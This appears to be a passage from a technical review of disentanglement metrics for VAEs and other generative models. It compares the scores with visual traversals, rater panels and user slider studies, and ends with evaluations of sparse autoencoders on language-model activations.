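| β-VAE | 0.373 | 0.501 | 0.135 | 0.212 | 0.517 | 4.599 | 3.8 |
| Info-VAE | 0.381 | 0.523 | 0.128 | 0.210 | 0.514 | 4.591 | 3.8 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.385 | 0.587 | 0.127 | 0.188 | 0.358 | 4.351 | 3.8 |
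| DIP-VAE-II | 0.359 | 0.584 | 0.111 | 0.163 | 0.340 | 4.023 | 3.5 |

β-TCVAE came first and DIP-VAE-II last. When Abdi and colleagues looked at the traversals, they judged that no model had truly disentangled the factors. But they found DIP-VAE-II's traversals promising compared with those of higher-scoring methods, and it left the fewest of its 20 code dimensions unused. They concluded that the five metrics were inadequate.

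The individual scores conflict with this impression less than their sums do. β-TCVAE has the highest sum, but three other methods overtake it when IRS is left out. Locatello and colleagues also found that DIP-VAE-I consistently scored lower than other methods on IRS but about the same on the other metrics. DIP-VAE-II has the second-highest FactorVAE score, almost level with DIP-VAE-I.

The number of dimensions each model used may explain some of the remaining conflict. MPI3D has seven factors, so a 20-dimensional code with one dimension per factor would leave 13 unused. Abdi and colleagues considered it an advantage that DIP-VAE-II used more dimensions than the other models. But MIG and SAP measure compactness, so they fall if the extra dimensions contain copies of factors. DIP-VAE-II came last on both, and also came last on DCI by a small margin.

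For their visual comparison, Abdi and colleagues show traversals from only one random image per model, and they report no blinding. They admit that they did too little tuning and that training was too short, because the competition for which they prepared the models allowed only eight hours. They also give one score per method, with no spread over random seeds, although the seed alone can change scores a great deal. The study establishes only that one team liked the traversals of the model with the lowest total score, but Sepliarskaia and colleagues cite it as having shown that the metrics are inconsistent with visual assessments.

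### Two models that look alike

Locatello and colleagues give a clearer example, using two models trained on Shapes3D. A FactorVAE has a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI disentanglement of 0.77, while a DIP-VAE-I has a MIG of 0.33 and a DCI disentanglement of 0.94. By eye, the researchers find the two about equally disentangled. They add that the DIP-VAE-I may even be better, because a dimension of the FactorVAE slightly changes the object's shape when it shouldn't.

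The metrics can rank the models in opposite orders because MIG compares dimensions for each factor, while DCI disentanglement compares factors for each dimension. Shapes3D has six factors, and both models have ten code dimensions. Two invented codes of this size come close to the real scores:

- **Code A** uses six dimensions. Each contains 80% of the information about its own factor and 14% of the information about one other factor, and each factor leaks into only one other dimension.
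- **Code B** uses all ten dimensions, and each follows a single factor perfectly. Two factors have one dimension each, and the other four have two copies each.

In code A, the gap for every factor is 0.80 − 0.14, so MIG is 0.66. In code B, the gap is 1 for two factors and 0 for the four with copies, so MIG is 2/6, or 0.33.

If importance is proportional to information, each dimension that code A uses has importance shares of 0.85 and 0.15. The entropy of these shares is 23% of the maximum for six factors, so code A's DCI disentanglement score is 0.77. Code B scores 1, and slight mixing would lower its score to 0.94.

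The real models may not have this structure, but copies are plausible in a DIP-VAE-I. Its penalty pushes the variance of every dimension's mean towards 1, so a dimension can't easily stay unused. If six dimensions encode the six factors, the other four still have to encode something about the image.

Someone looking at traversals mainly checks whether each row changes only one thing, which is closer to modularity than to compactness. They can easily overlook or forgive two rows that both change the wall colour. On this pair, the researchers' tentative preference agrees with DCI disentanglement and conflicts only with MIG.

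It is hard to say how typical the pair is. Locatello and colleagues say one can find similar examples for other metrics by looking for models on which the scores disagree strongly. MIG and DCI disentanglement usually agree well, but their 1,800 Shapes3D models form about 1.6 million pairs, so a search would find striking disagreements even if they were rare. The example shows that one model can have twice the MIG of another without looking better to an expert, but not how often this happens or whether people without training would also judge the two models equal.

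### Faults that anyone could see

Some mismatches between score and inspection are less subjective. Kim and Mnih give an example of a model that gets a perfect BetaVAE score but misses one factor, rotation, as no row of its traversal rotates the shape.

In *Beta-VAE Reproducibility*, Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues (2021) tried to reproduce the original β-VAE results on dSprites. Their models had almost perfect BetaVAE scores, but only about two of the five factors looked well learned in the traversals, and even those might have been mixed.

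Fil and colleagues also noticed that Higgins and colleagues had left shape out when computing the BetaVAE score. For a β-VAE with β = 4 and a simple fully connected network, Fil and colleagues got a median of 95% with the other four factors but only 77% with all five. Principal component analysis averaged 89% with four. These results add to the evidence against the BetaVAE score, which had already failed on hand-built mixtures, but not against MIG or DCI, which Fil and colleagues did not compute.

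The FactorVAE score can also miss a visible difference. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* compares a β-TCVAE that scores 0.774 with a β-VAE that scores 0.751. Duan and colleagues found the β-VAE clearly more disentangled in the traversals, and it also had a higher UDR, their label-free score (0.607 against 0.444). But they invented UDR and picked the examples, so independent judges would have made the comparison more convincing.

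Averaging over factors can also hide a fault, as it did when models mixed two correlated factors. When Träuble and colleagues recomputed the scores for the correlated pair alone, only DCI revealed the mixing, while the other metrics still showed a weak trend or none. A traversal in which object size and viewing angle change together would reveal such mixing directly.

Scores and visual impressions sometimes agree, as *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) reports for Shapes3D and MPI3D. Encoders trained on several tasks at once had the best scores, and their traversals changed the object's properties independently, though not perfectly. On Shapes3D, the traversals for an encoder trained on one task changed only the wall colour, and those for an untrained encoder were the least informative. These differences are large, however, and ranking models that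 have all learned something is a harder test for a metric.

### Why traversals mislead

In a row of images, the same dimension can appear to control different factors depending on the starting image. On the plane in Zietlow and colleagues' entangled β-VAEs, direction from the origin gives the wall colour and distance gives the viewing angle. If the starting image has the code (1, 0), raising the first dimension to 2 doubles the distance and leaves the direction unchanged, so only the viewing angle changes and the dimension looks disentangled. From (0, 2), raising the same dimension by 1 turns the direction by 27 degrees and increases the distance by only 12%, so it looks mostly like a colour dimension.

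Changing one dimension at a time also hides effects that appear only when two dimensions change together. For a single starting image and seven steps per dimension, an ordinary traversal of a ten-dimensional code takes 70 images. Showing every pair of dimensions on a seven-by-seven grid would take 2,205.

Traversals and most metrics can also disagree even if both are accurate, because the metrics depend on the encoder and traversals depend on the decoder. The metrics use the codes that the encoder computes for images in the dataset, while a traversal shows what the decoder does with codes that a researcher has altered, including combinations of values that the encoder may never produce. For example, suppose the encoder stores size twice and the decoder averages the two copies. Moving one copy changes the size half as much as moving both would, and the viewer can't tell whether that dimension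 has a weak effect on size or is one of two copies.

Researchers also choose which images to print. Barami and colleagues illustrate their benchmark by transferring one property at a time between two animated characters, and one model turns the hair green when it should be purple. They consider such pictures useful for finding failures, but warn that cherry-picking becomes more likely when the data have many attributes or the model's output is partly random. They recommend using pictures to support scores, not as the main evidence. If varying a dimension appears to change only one property for just one starting image in ten, a researcher who tries 20 images has an 88% chance of finding at least one misleading example to print.

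### Panels of raters

More raters and more starting images would fix some of these problems. The closest studies are of image generators such as generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to turn random codes into images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Researchers look for directions in the generator's code space along which the image changes in one understandable way.

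Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, trained a network to identify which direction the code had been shifted in, given the images from before and after the shift. They learned the directions together with this network, so that the changes would be easy to tell apart. They used the network's accuracy as an automatic score.

They also recruited eleven assessors with a background in machine learning or computer vision. Each assessor saw every direction applied to ten random starting codes and answered two questions: whether it worked consistently, and whether it affected a single factor that was easy to interpret. A direction counted as interpretable only if both answers were yes. The table compares the automatic score with the share of positive verdicts, for a generator of anime faces and for BigGAN, a generator of many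 kinds of photographs:

| Directions | Anime: automatic | Anime: assessors | BigGAN: automatic | BigGAN: assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| Single code dimensions | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Learned | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.69 |

An effect can be easy to distinguish from others without making sense to a person. On BigGAN, random directions scored higher on the automatic measure than single code dimensions, but the assessors found the single dimensions interpretable more than three times as often. On anime faces, the network could identify random directions 85% of the time, but the assessors found none of them interpretable.

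This score does not use known factors, so the result doesn't apply directly to MIG or DCI. Voynov and Babenko say that high accuracy does not imply interpretability. They report no blinding, and a panel of specialists may judge differently from other people.

Later studies use similar panels. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) had 16 assessors with a background in computer vision judge directions in a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. A direction passed only if its effect was smooth, easy to interpret and consistent over all eight examples. Only two assessors judged each direction, so the study gives little basis for measuring how much people agree.

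Other panels compared methods for editing faces. In *Surrogate Gradient Field for Latent Space Manipulation* (2021), 20 participants made 400 choices between two methods, picking the result that best changed one attribute while keeping the rest the same. They preferred the method with the better automatic disentanglement score 61% of the time, which is modest agreement.

*Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization* (2024) asked 20 people to rank four methods on seven directions. The test used 100 random starting codes, five for each person. The ranking combined how convincing the intended change was with how well everything else stayed fixed. A method could therefore rank higher for making a more convincing change, such as a more realistic bald head, even if it separated the factors no better.

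Some researchers now replace the panel with vision-language models. *DUNE* (2026) used three of them to compare units from image-recognition networks. Each model received two grids, each showing the nine images that most strongly activated one unit, and picked the more coherent grid. Comparing 12 methods took 19,800 presentations per model, far more than most human panels could manage.

Such judges agree with people more on some questions than on others. Barami and colleagues compared a vision-language model's labels with human annotations on 100 samples of real video. The labels matched every time for the speaker's sex, but only 63% of the time for shirt colour. In four of the five experiments in *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of image generators, a model agreed with individual annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. In the fifth, the model labelled 53 of 114 stick-like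 objects as clear baseball bats when the annotators no longer recognised any of the 114 as bats. This reduced the measured frequency of the main outcome from 87.5% to 37.5%.

None of these panels judged traversals from models that had also been scored against known factors, so their judgments don't show whether MIG or DCI scores would agree with independent raters. The panels gave opinions, whereas *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021) measured how well people could use a code.

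## Experiments with users

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues gave users a slider for each code dimension and asked them to turn one of a model's outputs into another. They also computed DCI disentanglement and MIG for some of the models, so these scores can be compared directly with what users could do with the same codes.

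### Matching a target with sliders

Ross and colleagues call the task interactive reconstruction. Each question has four steps:

1. The program draws two codes at random, usually from those of images that the model did not see in training.
2. It decodes both and shows the user the two outputs. One is the starting image and the other is the target.
3. The user moves the sliders. The starting image changes at once, and a meter shows how closely it matches the target.
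4. The question ends when the match is close enough. A user who has tried for a set time without success may skip it.

The model's own decoder generates the target, so some slider setting always reproduces it exactly, even if the model is poor.

For dSprites, the distance between an image x and a target x′ is

d(x, x′) = Σᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / Σᵢ ( |xᵢ| + |x′ᵢ| )

where i runs over the pixels and black is 0. The distance is 0 for identical images and 1 for two white shapes that don't overlap at all. The denominator stops the black background, which is nearly always the same, from counting as agreement. Users had to bring the distance down to 0.1, which the meter showed as a 90% match, and they could skip after 30 seconds of activity.

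The program recorded almost every movement of the sliders. From these records and a short question after each model, Ross and colleagues calculated five measures:

- the completion rate, or share of questions solved
- the time per question
- the distance the user moved the sliders
- the difficulty, which users rated from 1 to 7
- the error AUC (area under the curve), which adds up the squared difference between image and target over the time spent on a question, so that someone who wanders around before finding the target gets a higher value than someone who heads straight for it

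Users can solve a question by trial and error, but the hypothesis was that they would be quicker and more reliable once they knew what each slider did, and that they would learn this from the task if the sliders had meanings they could learn. Unlike a printed traversal, the task also lets users see how two dimensions act together.

### The baseline task

For comparison, other users looked at one code dimension at a time. They saw an output and guessed whether the dimension's value was low, medium or high. In one version of the task, they could refer to traversals, with seven steps from each of five starting codes. In the other, they could refer to eight examples each of low, medium and high values. Users learned after each guess whether they were right.

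Ross and colleagues deliberately left out of this baseline the two features they thought made their own task informative, joint control of all the dimensions and constant feedback. This makes the baseline easy to beat. But most papers also present their models through traversals, so it matters whether people can learn anything from them.

### Results on data with known factors

The main experiment used dSprites and Sinelines, a dataset that Ross and colleagues made for the purpose. Each example in Sinelines is a curve of 64 points, the sum of a straight line and a wave:

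xₜ = v₁t + v₂ + v₃ sin(v₄t + v₅)

The five factors are the line's slope and intercept and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase.

Each dataset had three models with five dimensions: an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE, and a "ground-truth" model whose sliders were the factors themselves. For Sinelines, the ground-truth model was the formula. For dSprites, it was a decoder trained to draw images from the recorded factors.

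Ninety crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk took part, 15 for each combination of dataset and task. Since two of the three tasks were versions of the baseline, only 30 of the 90 did interactive reconstruction. Each of them used all three models, in random order, for five questions per model. The averages were:

| Dataset and model | DCI disentanglement | MIG | Completion rate | Difficulty (1–7) | Error AUC (thousands) |
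|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites: autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 6.93 | 55.8 |
| dSprites: VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 6.20 | 60.1 |
| dSprites: ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 4.20 | 23.6 |
| Sinelines: autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 5.87 | 163.5 |
| Sinelines: VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 4.07 | 59.6 |
| Sinelines: ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 4.00 | 52.0 |

DCI and MIG ranked the models in the same order as users' completion rates and difficulty ratings did, on both datasets. The study therefore gives no support to the claim that these metrics fail to separate models that people find more or less interpretable. The baseline guessing task did fail to separate them. Ross and colleagues write in the abstract that interactive reconstruction distinguishes entangled from disentangled models more reliably than "baseline approaches", by which they mean the guessing task, not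 the disentanglement metrics. They criticize the metrics for requiring ground truth and for never having been tested on people.

When the baseline included examples, the share of correct guesses on dSprites was 0.61 for the autoencoder, 0.76 for the VAE and 0.75 for the ground-truth model. On Sinelines, the autoencoder scored highest at 0.81, followed by the VAE at 0.67 and the ground-truth model at 0.65. Random guessing would score 0.33. Traversals did not help either, with scores on dSprites of 0.56 for the autoencoder, 0.73 for the VAE and 0.60 for the ground-truth model.

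Some of the reversal comes from factors that are simple to understand but hard to read off an image. A rotation near 0° looks the same as one near 360°, so users can't tell a low value from a high one. You can't see a wave's frequency when its amplitude is close to zero. The autoencoder's examples sometimes varied so little within each level that users could match them by appearance. Users who talked through their reasoning said they did this without trying to work out what the dimension meant.

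The layout of the traversals also affected accuracy. Crowdworkers were almost always right about the y-position of a shape in dSprites but struggled with its x-position, probably because the shape moved in the same direction as the row of images. So printed traversals can make even a perfectly disentangled dimension hard to read. But crowdworkers had to identify the value of a dimension, not its meaning, so someone could fail to place a shape on a three-point scale while knowing that the dimension moves it sideways.

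### How closely the scores and the users agree

The agreement in order is weaker evidence than the table suggests. The ground-truth models have perfect scores by construction, and people could be expected to do best with sliders that were, in effect, labelled with the factors. The comparison between the autoencoder and the VAE is more informative because both were learned. DCI and MIG ranked those two correctly both times, which would happen by chance one time in four.

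Nor do the sizes of the differences match. One way to check is to place the VAE on a scale on which the autoencoder is at 0% and the ground-truth model at 100%:

| Measure | VAE on dSprites | VAE on Sinelines |
|---|---|---|
| MIG | 6% | 12% |
| DCI disentanglement | 30% | 24% |
| Completion rate | 60% | 59% |
| Difficulty | 27% | 96% |
| Error AUC | −13% | 93% |

Both VAEs are well over halfway to the ground-truth model in completion rate, but close to the autoencoder in MIG. A MIG of 0.09 can therefore greatly understate how usable a code is.

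The other two measures differ sharply between the datasets. The VAEs have the same DCI disentanglement, 0.40, but users rated the dSprites VAE almost as hard as the autoencoder (6.20) and the Sinelines VAE about as easy as the ground-truth model (4.07). Error AUC differs in the same way, and on dSprites the VAE did slightly worse than the autoencoder, though that difference could easily be chance. Even if Sinelines is an easier dataset, that can't explain the whole gap, because the scale already adjusts for how hard people found the other two models on each dataset.

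The pilot sessions suggest a better explanation. Three graduate students thought aloud while they tried some of the tasks and models. One found that two dimensions of the dSprites VAE moved the shape along diagonal paths that weren't straight, which confused the student and forced them to experiment at random. Another, working with the Sinelines VAE, quickly found one slider for the slope and one for the vertical position, and had trouble only with the wave. Both codes are partly entangled, but the Sinelines VAE kept two of the most visible properties separate. DCI disentanglement averages over the dimensions and gives no extra weight to the properties that people notice most.

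MIG was somewhat higher for the Sinelines VAE (0.15 against 0.09), so the difference was at least in the right direction. But a comparison of only two VAEs is not a reason to prefer MIG to DCI.

### Handwritten digits

Ross and colleagues then used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They couldn't compute DCI or MIG because nobody knows the full set of factors behind a person's handwriting. The results therefore show which methods people found easier to use, but not whether the metrics would have predicted this.

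Three of the models were new to the study: a β-TCVAE with β = 10, an InfoGAN and a semi-supervised β-TCVAE. InfoGAN is a generative adversarial network trained so that part of its code carries as much information as possible about the image. The semi-supervised model received each digit's label during training as an extra code dimension. Its users could pick the digit with a row of buttons and adjust the style with sliders.

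Each of 105 crowdworkers answered seven questions using one model, with 15 people per model. Each question required a 75% overlap with the target, and participants could skip it after 45 seconds.

| Model | Completion rate | Difficulty (1–7) | Error AUC (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, 5 dimensions | 0.38 | 5.60 | 15.7 |
| VAE, 5 | 0.40 | 5.87 | 18.6 |
| InfoGAN, 5 | 0.51 | 5.67 | 21.3 |
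| β-TCVAE, 5 | 0.62 | 5.00 | 16.0 |
| Semi-supervised, 5 | 0.73 | 3.40 | 6.3 |
| Autoencoder, 10 | 0.35 | 5.27 | 47.8 |
| Semi-supervised, 10 | 0.71 | 4.40 | 7.6 |

Researchers widely expect a VAE's code to be more interpretable than an autoencoder's. On MNIST, the VAE barely beat the autoencoder on completion and did worse on difficulty and error. These results don't show that the two are equally interpretable, because the spread that Ross and colleagues report gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.19 to 0.23 for the difference in completion.

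The semi-supervised model did best on every measure. Much of its advantage probably comes from the buttons, since all ten people in a separate think-aloud study remarked on being able to choose the number. This is good evidence that people benefit from a control for a concept they already have. It is weaker evidence about disentangling without labels, for which the β-TCVAE is the relevant case.

The ten students in the think-aloud study each used an autoencoder, a β-TCVAE and a semi-supervised model. Five students worked with five-dimensional codes and five with ten-dimensional ones, and they could type a name next to each slider. With five dimensions, everyone could name at least one dimension of both the β-TCVAE and the semi-supervised model, but no autoencoder dimension got more than one label. Students also agreed more on names for the semi-supervised model. Several independently wrote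 "rotate" or "skew" for the same slider, whereas many labels for the β-TCVAE described one digit turning into another, such as "3-5-6".

The students rated whether they understood many of the dimensions on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.6 for the five-dimensional semi-supervised model, 1.4 for the autoencoder, and only 2.4 for the ten-dimensional semi-supervised model. Yet crowdworkers completed nearly as many questions with the ten-dimensional model as with the five-dimensional one. The larger model may have still been usable partly because some of its sliders hardly did anything. Users labelled these sliders "nothing" or "ignore" and could then leave them alone.

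### Weaknesses of the study

Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests, so they lowered their threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.00011. Many differences are not significant at that level. On both synthetic datasets, completion rates differ significantly between the autoencoder and ground truth, but the more informative difference, between the autoencoder and the VAE, is not significant (p = 0.0009 on dSprites and 0.002 on Sinelines). On MNIST, even the difference in completion rates between the autoencoder and the semi-supervised model is not significant (p = 0.0006), though their difference in error AUC is.

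This threshold is harsh because most of the 435 tests have little to do with the main question. Completion rate is the obvious main measure, and there are six pairwise comparisons of it on the synthetic data. Correcting for only those six would raise the threshold to 0.008, and all six would pass. Choosing the set of tests after seeing the results weakens this evidence somewhat, but the VAE's advantage over the autoencoder on synthetic data is probably real.

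The evidence for the β-TCVAE is weaker. The published averages and standard deviations imply an uncorrected p-value of about 0.015 for the difference between its completion rate and the five-dimensional autoencoder's. Its median error was lower (10.5 against 14.5), but its average error was not, because of a few extreme users. Ross and colleagues conclude that methods which improve disentanglement on synthetic data also improve interpretability on real data. Their results suggest this, but they never gave users a β-TCVAE trained on synthetic data, so no model designed for disentanglement has both a score and a user result in this study.

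The MNIST results also exclude everyone who solved none of the seven questions. This left 88% of the people who used the ten-dimensional semi-supervised model but only 42% of those who used the ten-dimensional autoencoder. If everyone else had solved nothing, counting them would lower the completion rate from 0.71 to 0.62 for the semi-supervised model and from 0.35 to 0.15 for the autoencoder. The exclusions therefore probably made the autoencoder look better than it was and the gap between the two models look narrower. Some people using InfoGAN or the semi-supervised model never noticed that they could use the buttons, which complicates the results for those two models.

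More fundamentally, each method appears to be represented by only one trained network of each size. The p-values account for differences between people but not between training runs, and Locatello and colleagues found that the random seed alone can change a model's disentanglement considerably. With a different seed, the VAE trained on MNIST might have beaten the autoencoder by a wide margin or lost to it.

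### Understanding or searching?

Perhaps users understood none of the models, and some models are just easier to search. Ross and colleagues consider a version of this objection based on the range of images a model can produce. A model that reconstructs images poorly tends to have a small range, so someone who moves the sliders at random should match the target sooner.

They reply with two counterexamples. On Sinelines, the ground-truth model can reproduce every curve exactly, and users still did best with it. On MNIST, the semi-supervised model reconstructs images better than the β-TCVAE, with an error of 20.8 against 25.4, and users also did better with it.

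However, the objection fits the rest of their data fairly well. On dSprites the reconstruction errors are 6.5 for the autoencoder, 8.1 for the VAE and 8.9 for the ground-truth model, the same order as the completion rates. The VAE also has a higher error than the autoencoder on Sinelines and MNIST. The difference in completion between the semi-supervised model and the β-TCVAE could be due to chance, although the difference in rated difficulty probably isn't. The only clear counterexample comes from Sinelines, and it involves a model that was not learned.

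A disentangled code could also be easier to search, letting users finish sooner without learning what the sliders do. Suppose a heart has to move four steps up, and a user adjusts one slider at a time, bringing the heart as close to the target as that slider allows. If one slider moves the heart sideways and the other moves it up, one pass through the sliders is enough. If the second slider instead moves the heart diagonally, up and to the right, it gets closest when the heart is two steps up and two steps too far right. The sideways slider then corrects the horizontal error, leaving the heart two steps short, and each further pass halves the remaining distance.

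Some users in the think-aloud study did work like this. When they couldn't make sense of a model, they watched the meter and pushed each slider until the number stopped rising. One said this took so little thought that they could hold a conversation at the same time. But when people understood the dimensions, they described choosing the right slider and knowing in advance which way to move it. Performance also improved most consistently from the early questions to the late ones for the ground-truth and semi-supervised models, as one would expect if users were learning what the sliders meant.

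So the completion rate most likely reflects both understanding and ease of search. The names people gave the sliders are better evidence of understanding, but they come from ten students and a dataset on which nobody could compute the metrics.

The meter was a weak point. Eight of the ten students said its percentage did not match their sense of how similar two digits looked. Removing the meter would have made blind search harder, and the closest later study left it out.

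### Later experiments

No direct replication of the study appears to have been published by late 2026, although its code is public in the repository *interactive reconstruction* (2021), with a warning that newer versions of the software may fail to convert the models for use in a web browser. *Selecting Interpretability Techniques for Healthcare Machine Learning models* (Sierra-Botero, Molina-Taborda and colleagues, 2024) includes the task among eight techniques for health care but adds no new results from users.

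The closest follow-up, *GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022), varied the number of sliders instead of the model. It had 138 people use between one and ten sliders to match target faces from StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network. Each slider controlled one principal component of the generator's internal code, starting with those that account for the most variation. The interface had no meter, because users in the earlier study had sometimes relied on it and ignored the sliders.

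Each additional slider increased the number of adjustments by an estimated 19% and made the result less accurate. It also cut the odds of the sliders getting a higher interpretability rating by about a third. Dang and colleagues recommend showing users no more than three to five sliders.

This bears on the assumption that people can understand a whole code if they can understand each dimension. None of the standard metrics lowers a code's score for having many dimensions, as long as each follows its own factor, so a perfect code for 50 factors would score as well as one for five. But people struggled with just ten sliders. The number of sliders may not be the only cause, since later principal components account for less variation and may also mean less to people. Everyone also did the tasks in order of increasing size, so tiredness may have contributed.

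In half of the tasks in this study, each slider had five preview images along it, in effect a traversal that updated with every move. With the previews, people overshot their targets less often and switched less between sliders, but they were not faster or more accurate by a statistically significant margin. Dang and colleagues judge that the previews taught people how to use the sliders without giving them a deeper understanding of the dimensions. The most common suggestion from participants was to label the sliders.

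*LatentGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a similar set of sliders with an interface in which users choose a region of the generator's code space and then explore the main directions of variation within it. Fifteen students used both to recreate pictures of wild animals. They were about equally accurate with each, but took longer with the new interface. Several found a slider harder to interpret when it changed more than one feature, and some noticed that different sliders had overlapping effects. The first problem corresponds to a lack of modularity and the second to a lack of compactness. This suggests that both properties matter to users, though Li and colleagues measured neither.

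They also had trouble measuring success. In several cases, the image from the new interface looked closer to the target even though its code was further from the target's code. Completion rates and error measures depend on which distance measure a researcher picks, as the students who distrusted the MNIST meter had already found.

Other studies used learned dimensions differently. In *GANravel* (2023), people disentangled directions in an image generator and rated their own success, so the ratings show that they were satisfied but not whether others would interpret the directions the same way. *LatentCLR* (2021) relied on crowdworkers' opinions of directions in BigGAN. In *From Embeddings to Exploration*, Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues (2026) had 16 computer scientists study an image classifier using a β-VAE. Users could pick any point on a map of the β-VAE's code space, including points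 between the training images, and see the decoded image and the classifier's prediction. Compared with a fixed map of the training images, this helped them work out what change to an image would alter the prediction. The study did not test whether a more disentangled β-VAE would have worked better.

Vanbrabant and colleagues also describe Metta and colleagues' Identikit Game, in which players turn one image into another by adjusting the dimensions of a β-VAE. The game shows only the two most relevant dimensions at a time, on a grid of images. Players don't have to handle many sliders, but they no longer see the whole code at once.

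None of these later experiments compares codes with different disentanglement scores. Dang and colleagues proposed a study that would vary both the interface and the degree of disentanglement. On Shapes3D, it could include several training runs of each method and pairs of models on which MIG and DCI disagree, such as the two that Locatello and colleagues found equally good by eye. It would have to be much larger than the earlier study. If each person used a single model and completion rates varied as much as they did on MNIST, a comparison with 15 people per model would miss a true difference smaller than about 0.2 more than half the time. Detecting a difference of 0.1 with 80% probability would take about 115 people per model.

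## The metrics applied to features of large models

The user experiments mostly involved codes with ten dimensions or fewer. Researchers now apply disentanglement metrics to codes with tens of thousands of dimensions, which they extract from large language models to study how the models work.

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, its activations, and updates this list layer by layer. Llama2-7B, for example, uses 4,096 numbers per token. Each position in the list is called a neuron, and a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap slightly.

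A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that tries to recover these directions. It rewrites the activations x as a longer code f, then rebuilds them:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Researchers call each number in f a feature, and the matching column of W₂ is that feature's direction. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ

The second term keeps most features at zero for any given token. Some variants, such as the Top-K SAE, instead keep only the k largest features.

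Unlike a VAE, which compresses its input into a much shorter code, an SAE produces a code much longer than its input. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Even this may be too few. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) assume that a language model always has more true features than an SAE can hold. Nobody has a list of these true features, so evaluators can't score an SAE against all of them the way they can score a VAE against all the factors in dSprites.

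### Scoring features against known concepts

One way around this is to write text with a few known concepts. Mueller, Lee and colleagues, in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. Each has a label for voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They fed the sentences to Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M and trained several kinds of SAE on the activations. In some runs they made two labels, such as positive sentiment and science, correlate in the training sentences. The labels stayed independent in the test sentences, so correlated factors could not inflate the scores.

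Their version of MCC takes the feature that correlates best with each concept value, without requiring a different feature for each. They guarded against chance matches by measuring the correlations on the test sentences.

Linear probes, classifiers trained on the labels, beat the SAEs by a wide margin until the correlation in the training data reached 0.9. Among the unsupervised methods, Top-K SAEs and sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs) did best. An SSAE learns from the differences between the activations for two sentences, and its MCC stayed steady even when the two concepts were perfectly correlated in training.

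The DCI scores help explain why the SAEs' MCC was far from 1. Disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were high for every kind of SAE, but completeness was low. The codes were modular, in that most features followed one concept, but not compact, because each concept was spread over many features. A classifier's accuracy generally kept improving until it used about ten features.

DCI disentanglement can be too high when a code has many more dimensions than factors, as Joshi and colleagues found with linear mixtures. That can't fully explain the high scores here, because the models' own neurons also far outnumber the four concepts but did not score high.

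Without labels, an evaluator can compute MCC between two SAEs trained from different random seeds. This resembles UDR and has the same weakness. Agreement is also often low. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of an SAE's features recur when it is retrained with another seed.

### Changing one attribute inside the model

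A correlation between a feature and a concept doesn't show that the model uses the feature. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, introduced a test that intervenes on the model instead. Suppose a method has picked out some features that supposedly encode a city's continent:

1. Give the model a prompt that mentions Tokyo, and record the values of those features.
2. Give it the prompt "Paris is in the continent of", but replace the features' values with the ones from Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia".
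3. Make the same replacement for the prompt "People in Paris speak". The model should still answer "French".

The Cause score is the share of successes in step 2, and the Iso score (for "isolation") is the share in step 3. The Disentangle score is the average of the two. The dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with at least four attributes each. On Llama2-7B, the Disentangle scores, in per cent, included:

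| Method | Training signal | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all the activations | None | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal component analysis | None | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | None | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | Attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| MDAS | Correct answers after each replacement | 60.1 | 65.6 |

MDAS, which Huang and colleagues proposed, searches for directions that do well on both Cause and Iso. Its lead is larger than it looks, because even an intervention that changes nothing scores about 50%. Such an intervention has an Iso of 100% and a Cause of about 0%, provided that the model answers the original prompts correctly. The SAE did no better than this, perhaps partly because it reconstructs the activations imperfectly, which can change answers that should stay the same.

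No supervised method separated certain attributes, including country and language. This may not be a fault, because if a model infers a city's language from its country, changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its language. Iso would penalise this correct edit. IRS has the same problem with causally linked factors.

SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, now includes a version of RAVEL in which the evaluator trains a mask to choose which features to replace. Chanin reports a Disentangle score of 0.71 for a public SAE on Gemma-2-2B. This doesn't mean SAEs have improved since 2024, because the language model and the way of choosing features are both different.

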